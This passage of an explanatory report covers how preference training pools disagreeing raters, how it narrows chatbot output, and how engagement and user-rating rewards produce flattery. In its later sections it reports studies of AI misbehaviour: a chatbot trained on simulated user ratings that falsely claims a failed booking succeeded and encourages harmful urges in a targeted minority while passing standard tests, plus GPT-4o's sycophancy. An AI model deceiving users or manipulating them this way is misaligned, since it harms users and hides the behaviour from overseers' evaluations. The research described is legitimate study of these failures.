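The readers' comments also suggest that their tastes differed. In a pair that split four to three, one reader dismissed a story as "very nonsensical", while another called it "very cute" and thought the other story was all setup. Some readers may also have been careless. One described story A as predictable and story B as more authentic, but the published data record that reader's vote as A. Another typically took 108 seconds to read two stories and answer six questions. The researchers kept that reader's votes, partly because dropping them barely changed the overall result, but dropping the votes of someone who clicked at random might not change it much either.

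People's explanations also don't reliably show why they chose something. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot replies and then justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had picked. People failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One participant chose a reply linking Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the rejected reply, which wrongly said that Lucifer was a planet.

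Eleven of the 50 participants reported at least one swap when it happened, and another nine reported none at the time but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The experiment shows that a fluent reason for a choice is weak evidence of a firm preference, and the same caution applies to the story readers' comments. It doesn't show that participants had no preference, because the page no longer displayed the two replies side by side and they may have trusted the information on it.

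The story researchers also built an automatic judge from several language models. It scored each story separately on the five qualities and selected the one with the higher average. The judge selected the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%), while readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. It selected DeepSeek-R1's story in 19 of 20 pairs, although readers leaned towards DeepSeek-V3.

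The researchers had chosen the judge's components because their scores correlated fairly well (0.644) with people's ratings of the older stories. On the new pairs, the judge almost always showed the same preference, which the readers did not share. All five versions of the judge had this preference, but three used the same underlying model, so their agreement adds little evidence. A developer who replaced the seven readers with this judge would see no disagreement to investigate.

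### Asking the same people again

The story readers judged each pair once, so nobody knows whether they would have made the same choices a week later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, includes a small test of this. Participants compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that drew on personal information about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

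They chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%. The rate was higher when they had first called a reply much better (34 of 46) than when they had called it slightly better (17 of 29). That difference is in the expected direction, but it is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 79% if all 75 judgments were independent, but they came from only ten people, so they are not fully independent.

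People may be more consistent than a 68% repeat rate suggests. Someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time will make the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. A reward model's accuracy could therefore exceed the repeat rate. The researchers describe their model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the 73.9% at which people repeated such choices. But if everyone picked their usual favourite equally often, a 73.9% repeat rate would mean they did so about 85% of the time, and a model that always predicted the usual favourite would be right about 85% of the time.

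Some of the 24 mismatches may have been ties rather than reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same". They gave that answer in 18% of the judgments kept from the main study. If they did so equally often in the repeat test, about 14 of the mismatches were ties and ten were reversals. Excluding ties, participants would then have chosen the same side about 84% of the time.

*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, includes a similar check by accident. Three annotators predicted the choices other people had made about conversations, but one conversation turned out to be an annotator's own from weeks before. That annotator matched 60.0% of their own earlier pairwise choices, slightly less than the average of 63.6% for other people's. This is only one person and one conversation, so it can only illustrate the problem. On a separate set of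 yes-or-no judgments, the same annotator did better on their own conversation, with 80.5% against 73.4%.

In a larger repeat study from medical ethics, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. For the larger of two experiments, they recruited 82 people, who attended up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides switched and their details reordered. The researchers excluded people who answered fewer than half the questions, and they dropped any session in which a participant failed an attention check.

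One of the repeated pairs of patients split people almost evenly, 53% to 47%. The first patient would gain ten years of life and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years and be able to work longer hours, but was obese and had spent less time on the waiting list. On average, people gave their own more frequent answer 86.4% of the time, a measure that cannot fall below 50%. We can estimate from this average and the spread between people that two answers from the same person matched roughly 80% of the time, compared with only about 50% for answers from two different people.

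People disagreed with one another about 50% of the time and with themselves about 20% of the time. The gap of 30 percentage points indicates stable differences between people, but even these apparently firm moral views shifted quite often, and more often when people found the decision difficult. On three easy pairs, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time.

For chatbot replies, instability seems to explain more of the disagreement. The contractors who compared replies for InstructGPT disagreed with one another 27% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers about 37% of the time. In the test with remembered facts, people failed to repeat their own choices 32% of the time. Taken at face value, these figures mean that people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, as we would expect if the disagreement were random error.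 If 14 of the mismatches were ties, however, people reversed their choices only 16% of the time, and instability would account for roughly half of the disagreement between people.

These estimates are rough because they compare different people judging different replies. They still count against the conclusion that Zhang and colleagues drew from the replies alone. Many annotators who disagreed over whether a long or a short answer was better might have changed their own choice a few days later. Inconsistent raters are also hard to screen out, because in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raters' backgrounds, politics and personalities explained almost none of the differences in how consistent they were.

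The test with remembered facts could not show how much of the disagreement was taste, no matter how many people had come back, because each participant judged replies to their own questions and nobody else judged the same pairs. A developer could measure both agreement between raters and each rater's consistency over time by having several raters judge the same few hundred pairs, then asking all of them to judge those pairs again a few weeks later.

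## What a model learns from pooled ratings when raters disagree

Developers usually pool their raters' choices without knowing how many disagreements come from mistakes and how many from differences in taste. Fitting the reward model can change how much the minority's choices count, and so can training the language model afterward.

### How a 60–40 split can become 98–2

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short reply and 40% prefer a long one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores that best fit these choices differ by

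ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

A gap of 0.405 predicts exactly this split, so nothing has been lost yet. Training the language model changes the split, because it in effect multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(reward/β). If the reference model was equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.1, the short reply becomes exp(0.405/0.1) ≈ 57.7 times as probable as the long one, and the trained model gives it about 98% of the time.

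Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule. If a share p of raters prefers a reply to its only rival, then

weight of the reply = P_reference × p^(1/β)

They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the trained model gives the short reply if the reference model gave both replies equally often.

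| Raters who prefer the short reply | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

Direct preference optimisation has the same end point. In practice, training may stop well short of it, so the table shows the direction in which training pushes a model and doesn't predict how any particular chatbot will behave.

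Taking a majority vote on each pair before training makes the model favor the more popular reply more strongly. With five raters per pair, the short reply would win 68% of the majority votes. The reward gap would grow from 0.405 to 0.77, and with β at 0.1 the trained model would give the short reply 99.95% of the time.

As with any majority vote, whether this is a fault depends on why the 40% chose the long reply. If they misjudged it, the model avoids most of their mistakes. If they prefer long replies, then 98% of the time the model gives them a reply they don't want.

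Setting β to 1 would preserve the 60–40 split but also raters' mistakes. Suppose 10% of raters carelessly choose a repetitive reply over a good one. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, training with β at 1 would make it give the repetitive one 10% of the time. With β at 0.1, it would almost never do so.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the problem to β controlling both how varied the model's replies are and how close they stay to the reference model's. Their method sets the two separately by adding a parameter, α (alpha), to control variety. The weight of a reply becomes P_reference^(β/α) × p^(1/α). When α is 1 and the replies start with equal odds, the trained model matches the raters' shares whatever β is. In their experiments, a setting between this and ordinary training worked best. They suggest one reason is that some of the disagreement in their data was random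 error, which a model should not reproduce.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already proposed training that matches the proportions in the reward model, but only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or preference. To use this method, someone still has to decide which prompts meet that description.

### How the majority's favourite can lose

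With three or more replies, pooling can also change which reply comes first. Suppose 55% of raters rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, while all raters prefer B to C.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
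| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A reward model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons gives B the highest score. If A scores 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. These scores predict that 63% of raters would choose B over A, but only 45% do. This happens because a single score per reply can't match all three results, and B's score rises because it wins every comparison with C. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, a dialogue model trained on these scores would give B 99.5% of the time.

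Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to pooled comparisons ranks replies by their average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

B may well be the better reply to give everyone, since no rater ranks it last and 45% rank A last. It is more troubling that the result depends on C, which no rater ranks first. If the developer had never sampled C, the reward model would have scored A above B by 0.20, and the trained model would have given A 88% of the time. Whether a model happens to produce a third reply for comparison can therefore determine which of the other two it learns to give.

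Raters who understood this could change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who like A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 55% for A, 45% for B and 50% for C, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled training gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport. A hired rater who sees one pair at a time has little chance to act on it, but an organised group on a public comparison site might be able to.

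Many preference datasets have only two replies per prompt, and for two replies the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. The result applies most directly to projects such as InstructGPT, whose raters ranked several replies at once. It may also matter for datasets with two replies per prompt, because a reward model applies what it learns about length or tone on one prompt to others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to American universities. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on all customers' pooled choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The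 majority benefits slightly from shorter answers, but some poorer students lose advice they need to afford university.

### Reward models on disputed pairs

These examples assume that the reward model learns the raters' split accurately, but it may not. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets in which they had looked for causes of disagreement. They trained with either majority labels or every annotator's separate label, then tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

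A good reward model should give two responses clearly different scores when annotators agree on which is better, and similar scores when annotators are split. The table shows the average gap between the two scores for a model trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings.

| What annotators thought of the pair | Average gap between the two predicted scores |
|---|---|
| They agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
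| Most called it a tie | 0.86 |
| They disagreed | 1.22 |
| They disagreed, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The model favoured one reply almost as strongly in the most disputed pairs as in those with a clear winner. It did identify ties to some extent, so it didn't favour one reply strongly in every pair. Two replies that split opinion may differ more visibly than two that people find equally good, and the model may have responded to that difference.

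Using every annotator's label made the models less decisive overall but did not help them tell disputed pairs from agreed ones. The researchers measured this ability with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing would score 0.5, and all the ordinary reward models scored slightly worse, between 0.40 and 0.49.

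Zhang and colleagues then trained distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores for each reply. One version gives each reply an average score and a variance. It treats a score difference of less than 0.5 between two replies as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. It learns to match the mixture of labels annotators gave.

A model that estimates the spread of preferences as well as their average can distinguish replies that annotators agree are tied from replies they disagree about. Suppose the difference in score between two replies has an average of 0. If its standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of annotators will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts only 20% ties, with 23% of annotators significantly preferring one reply and 23% the other. An ordinary reward model would give a gap of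 0 in both cases.

| Reward model | MultiPref: picks the preferred reply | MultiPref: AUROC for disputes | HelpSteer2: picks the preferred reply | HelpSteer2: AUROC for disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

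On each dataset, the best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16, and the average-and-variance model did this without losing accuracy. But AUROCs of 0.615 and 0.648 are still weak, so a developer who used these models to find disputed pairs would miss many and flag many undisputed ones.

Part of the weakness may come from the labels. If a population is split 75 to 25 over a pair, four annotators drawn at random will all choose the same reply 32% of the time, and the researchers would count that pair as agreed. Even a model that correctly predicted the split would then seem to make mistakes. The test also can't show whether the model has learned to detect pairs on which tastes differ or pairs that are hard to judge, since both produce disagreement.

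### Twenty-five opinions on the same reply

Three to five annotators give only a rough idea of how opinion divides. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 judgments of replies to 50 requests from Infinity-Chat, a dataset of about 26,000 real requests to chatbots with no single right answer. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 replies from 1 to 5, and 25 people judged each of ten pairs of replies. People often disagreed about which reply was better, and for some pairs their answers were spread almost evenly over all the options.

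The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. The scores matched the ratings less closely for replies that people disagreed about and for replies that people had rated about equally good.

Part of that result follows from how correlation works. When people are evenly split over a reply, its average rating tends to fall near the middle of the scale, so a set of such replies has similar averages. Correlation drops when there is little variation to predict, even if the model's errors are no larger than usual. Some of the sets were also small, with only 15 replies in the most disputed 2% of the 750 rated. The study therefore doesn't establish that reward models score disputed replies less accurately. It is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model can give clearly different scores to replies that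 people, taken together, like about equally.

Researchers can also see what a single winner leaves out by letting raters accept more than one reply. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 20 Malaysians replies to questions about local life and values. Three people judged the three replies to each question and could accept as many as they liked. The question of when Malaysia became independent, for example, has two defensible answers, because Malaya became independent in 1957 but the federation called Malaysia was formed in 1963.

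For 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two of the three replies were acceptable to a majority. The researchers see this as a sign that people were judging from different cultural and historical points of view. Training towards a single winner would discard the other acceptable replies.

The 79% can't show that, however. Participants accepted 65% of the replies. If each had accepted replies at random at that rate, two or more replies would have won a majority on about 80% of the questions, which is close to the observed 79%. The figure mainly shows that people found most of the replies acceptable. That is still useful, because forced comparisons would have hidden it. But Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and one trained on comparisons might have given the acceptable replies similar scores. The larger loss would then come from a low β, which makes the dialogue model almost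 certain to give the highest-scoring reply even when the scores differ only slightly.

### Whether chatbots now give the same answers

If preference training turns a small majority into near certainty, a trained model should give similar answers each time it is asked the same question. Models trained on similar preferences might also resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues tested both ideas by asking 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine between their vectors.

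When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller cluster of answers compared it to a weaver. The researchers called the overall effect an "artificial hivemind".

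In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers had been compared with too low a baseline. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, which is about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so their similarity will easily exceed 0.1.

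Schaeffer and colleagues set a stricter baseline, using pairs of answers from 43 of the original models that responded to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers judged whether two ideas differed. In one of the original tests, 61% of same-question pairs were above 0.8. That is still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, but the effect is much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

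Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the metaphors directly. In the original models' answers, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% to weaving, so there was one dominant idea with many rare ones rather than two clusters. The river appeared in 81% of answers from 15 other models, many of them newer. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have also compared time to a river since ancient times, so without human answers nobody can tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. The researchers tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

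*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), from the following month, includes human answers. Repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, against 0.657 for answers from different people. This comparison favours finding a difference, because the model's answers all come from one source and the human answers come from several. A fairer comparison, using answers from different models, pointed the same way, and most pairs of models were more alike than people were. Among the languages tested, the pattern reversed only in Basque. On this evidence, models give less varied answers than people, though the size of the gap depends on the measure.

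### How much of the sameness comes from preference training

A model's answers could become more alike at any stage of training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after all its fine-tuning. Each version answered 200 questions ten times, and a program grouped answers that shared enough word pairs. Before fine-tuning, the ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 groups on average. Afterward, they fell into 3.58. The share of questions with all ten answers in one group rose from 1% to 28.5%. Fine-tuning made the wording less varied, but the comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the supervised training before it.

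Researchers who have examined each training stage separately disagree about which one reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that attributes the loss to the preference stage and finds that supervised training preserves variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that the stage where variety is lost depends on the training data. They followed Olmo 3, a model whose developers released a copy after every stage, along three training routes from the same starting point. The table shows how much the variety of meaning in the answers changed, as a percentage of the original model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

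| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised training | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from the output of just two other models and immediately lost most of its variety, which left little for preference training to remove. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources, and preference training then reduced its variety by another 23 points. The two models ended up with about the same variety. Some of Instruct's preference data came from a GPT model's judgments, so human raters can't account for all of that 23-point drop.

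On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety was not worth keeping because it consisted of different wrong answers. In creative writing, both versions lost most of their variety, but a model judge rated their stories above the original model's more than 97% of the time.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, conclude that models' favourite answers come from an earlier stage still, learning to predict text, and that later training strengthens them. In two families of models, answers were already very similar after supervised training, and preference training made them only slightly more so. To test whether supervised training had created the sameness, they fine-tuned a model on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor that compared time to a sandwich. The model still used a river in 48% of its metaphors about time and did not pick up the sandwich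 comparison. An odd example had to appear five to seven times to change what the model wrote, while a single copy of a metaphor it already favoured made that metaphor much more common. They chose questions on which models were known to converge, so preference training may matter more on other questions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that, depending on the dataset, some models are more varied than the people they are meant to imitate.

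Raters may prefer familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Verbalized Sampling*, using 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. Both replies in each pair answered the same prompt, and raters had found them equally correct. Raters still tended to score the reply with more probable wording as more helpful. The researchers measured probability with two different models that had only learned to predict text, and the effect was clear with both.

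To show what this does in training, they wrote the reward as

reward = true quality + w × log P_reference

where w is the strength of the liking for familiar text. Training then gives each reply a weight of

P_reference^(1 + w/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Suppose a model produces three equally good jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If w equals β, training squares these probabilities and rescales them, giving 78%, 20% and 2%. The most common joke becomes more common even though raters don't find it funnier than the others.

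Raters can disagree about which jokes are good and still train a model to tell similar ones. If their tastes cancel out when pooled, the jokes get equal scores for quality, and most raters' slight preference for familiar wording determines which one the model tells. Measuring the raters' choices more accurately would not help, because the choices themselves are biased.

The evidence for the bias is a correlation, though. Wording that has a high probability under a model may also be clearer, and a clear reply really is more helpful than a muddled one that is equally correct. We also can't use the measured strength of the bias directly in the formula to predict how much variety a chatbot will lose, because the researchers measured probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole reply.

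*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test with human preferences. It used replies that people had written and voted on, from Reddit and the question site Stack Exchange. It compared models trained on the same replies, either counting all replies equally or giving more weight to those with better votes. The stronger the weighting, the lower the probability the model gave to new replies written by people. The same thing happened when the weighting favoured unpopular replies. This would be expected if weighting narrows a model's replies, but a model could also fit people's writing worse without becoming more repetitive.

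A model that usually gives one answer may still be able to give others. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, the answers to creative tasks were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when the models gave one at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling a model to write like a poet who avoids clichés also made its metaphors more varied by their measures, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

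### Remedies, and what they do with mistakes

Researchers have proposed three main ways to keep rater disagreement in training. All three treat at least some disagreement as information, so they can go wrong when that disagreement is error.

| Remedy | Data it needs | What happens if the disagreement is error |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional rewards: predict a spread of scores for each reply | Several raters per reply, or graded scores | Replies that are hard to judge look divisive |
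| Group-aware objectives: weigh the interests of different groups of raters | Raters' groups, or enough linked choices to infer them | Careless raters can count as a group with its own interests |
| Personalised rewards: learn a separate score for each person | An ID and many choices for each person, including new users | The model learns people's slips as their tastes |

Distributional rewards work best when the developer knows that raters' aims really conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had been told to prefer helpful replies and others to prefer harmless ones. Even without labels showing which instruction each rater had received, their model detected where the two aims conflicted. Marking down replies with a wide spread of scores then made it much less likely to favour replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a chatbot's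 safety training. With ordinary ratings, the same method could mark down a correct answer to a difficult question because many raters misjudged it.

Collecting several ratings for each reply is expensive, and some newer methods try to do without them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that learns a spread of scores from ordinary comparisons, with optional labels of good, normal or bad. The method improved accuracy on tests of reward models by 2.9% to 7.4%. The paper argues that a spread with two peaks can represent two camps of raters. But more accurate picks of the preferred reply don't show that the predicted spread matches how people divide.

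Single comparisons can also hide how raters disagree. Suppose half of raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if all the raters tossed coins. If each anonymous rater judges one pair, the two datasets are identical, and no training method can tell them apart. If each rater ranks all three replies, the divided raters produce only two of the six possible orders, while coin-tossers produce all six. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) therefore argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that developers need judgments covering three replies to learn about hidden differences between raters.

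Group-aware methods replace the single pooled reward with one for each group. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) looks for models that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change would make one group better off without making another worse off. In the example with three ranked replies, this criterion rules out C, because both groups prefer B. The larger group prefers A to B and the smaller group prefers B to A, so the criterion doesn't choose between them. The developer still has to decide whose interests count for more. A rule that protected the worst-off group would pick B, because the smaller group ranks A last.

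The same rule would be harmful if the smaller group made up 45% of raters and had misread the instructions. It would also protect a tiny group of careless raters as much as a real minority, unless the developer had some other reason to believe the minority was real.

Personalisation avoids that choice by giving people different replies, but it needs the most data. Suppose everyone prefers the short reply but picks it only 60% of the time because the difference is hard to see. After five comparisons each, 32% of people will have chosen the long reply at least three times. A model that treated those choices as true preferences would give almost a third of its users replies they like less, while a pooled model would give everyone the reply they prefer. Developers can reduce the problem by starting from the average rater and adjusting only as evidence about a person builds up. Some methods also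 describe each person as a mixture of a few typical raters, so there is less to learn about each person.

The simplest remedy for some disagreements is for the chatbot to ask users what they want or to cover more than one possibility. But the language models that many developers use to judge chatbots may discourage asking. Zhang and colleagues had one such judge score replies to unclear requests. Replies that covered several meanings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. They also examined the 50 prompts in a popular benchmark that their distributional model rated most divisive. In six cases, the request was unclear and one chatbot asked what the user meant. That chatbot lost in five of them.

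## Whether engaging and human-like replies serve the user

Even if every rater preferred the same reply, more replies like it might not be good for the people who use the chatbot. This is hardly a concern with fluency and repetition, since nobody benefits from a chatbot that keeps repeating itself, but it is with engagingness and human-likeness. A person can enjoy a chat, spend a long time on it and be no better off a month later. Researchers measure enjoyment with a rating right after the chat, time spent with usage records, and benefit with later questions about the person's life.

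### The case for watching what people do

People usually return to things they value. Someone who opens an app every evening for a month spends time on it, and that is arguably better evidence of a preference than a click on a questionnaire. Measuring return visits also relies on users' own choices rather than a contractor's guesses about what users want, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on what "engaging" means.

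Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), its researchers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a small reward model to predict labels taken from users' behaviour. These labels recorded whether the user kept talking after a reply and whether they pressed a button to get a different one. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

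They tested three versions for 30 days on separate groups of new users and compared each with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

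These are relative changes. If 10% of users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best version would raise that to about 13%.

The signal that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest gain in retention. Chance may explain some of the gap between 12.1% and 24.7%, which is only about two standard errors if the paper's margins are standard errors. But a real difference is plausible, because a chatbot can keep someone talking by leaving things unresolved, which may not make them want to come back. A user who requests a different reply, by contrast, is complaining directly about the one they got.

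Users' explicit ratings were less informative. Of the replies they rated, 84.3% received the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings barely changed conversation length, while versions that predicted at least two or at least three stars raised it by 9% to 10%. Avoiding replies that users disliked seems to have mattered more than finding ones they loved.

User behaviour also reflects things other than the quality of a reply. When the researchers added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter. When a user has a task to complete, a long conversation can be a sign of failure. Someone who asks how to reset a router may leave after one clear answer but has to keep asking if the answer is vague.

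Irvine and colleagues wanted to entertain people, and retention is a reasonable measure of that. They did not measure whether users became happier or less lonely, or regretted the time they spent.

### How a ChatGPT update came to flatter people

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

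The update combined several changes, including the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and the company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As with LaMDA's weights, changing how much one signal counts can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a frank reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.5 on user rating, while a flattering one scores 0.8 on both. The frank reply scores higher, 1.25 to 1.20, if user ratings count half as much as the main reward, but the flattering reply does, 1.60 to 1.50, if they count equally.

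OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no results for the same update without the thumbs ratings, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery those ratings caused.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, which it later called "the wrong call". It released the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the night of the 27th and began restoring the previous version the next day.

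OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Three days later, it added that it would test for sycophancy before launches and block a launch over a model's personality even if users in live tests liked the model. It did not explain in either post how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

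In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude not to flatter people or try to maximise engagement or reliance, and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone's wellbeing is. Such statements describe what a developer intends, and separate tests are needed to check whether the models comply.

### What a model can learn from users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training on user ratings can go badly wrong. They had a small, safety-trained Llama model talk to users simulated by other language models, trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and then repeated the process.

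In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user did not see the error. Users gave worse ratings when the chatbot admitted the problem, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they rewarded it for doing so.

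The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Such a model could do better in a live test, since 98% of users would be as satisfied as before and the other 2% would be more satisfied.

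The remedies they tried had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In the booking setting, using another language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the chatbot from lying, but it began to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

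The researchers designed both the vulnerable users and their ratings, so the study can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harming them. The booking example doesn't depend on unusual users, though. Almost anyone would be pleased to hear that their flight was booked if they didn't yet know that it wasn't.

### Flattery and its effects

Experiments with real people have tested milder forms of flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which endorsed what they had done for only half of them. Compared with the others, this half rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality, rated themselves 25% more in the right, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

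Whether this harmed them depends partly on who was at fault, which the researchers could not establish for real conflicts. In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in disputes taken from Reddit, where the community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The effects were larger, at 62% for feeling in the right and 28% for willingness to make amends. Both experiments measured people's intentions rather than their actions.

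A preference for flattery can remain when ratings are pooled, as can a preference for familiar wording. Suppose two flatmates argue about the washing-up and each asks a chatbot who is right. They want opposite answers, but both reward the chatbot for agreeing with them. A paid rater with no stake in the dispute might be less likely to reward the flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People felt better and more understood after talking to the flattering chatbot than the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70),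 even though they spent about as much time with other people.

That difference is small, and the comparison can't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it. The researchers had also registered this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

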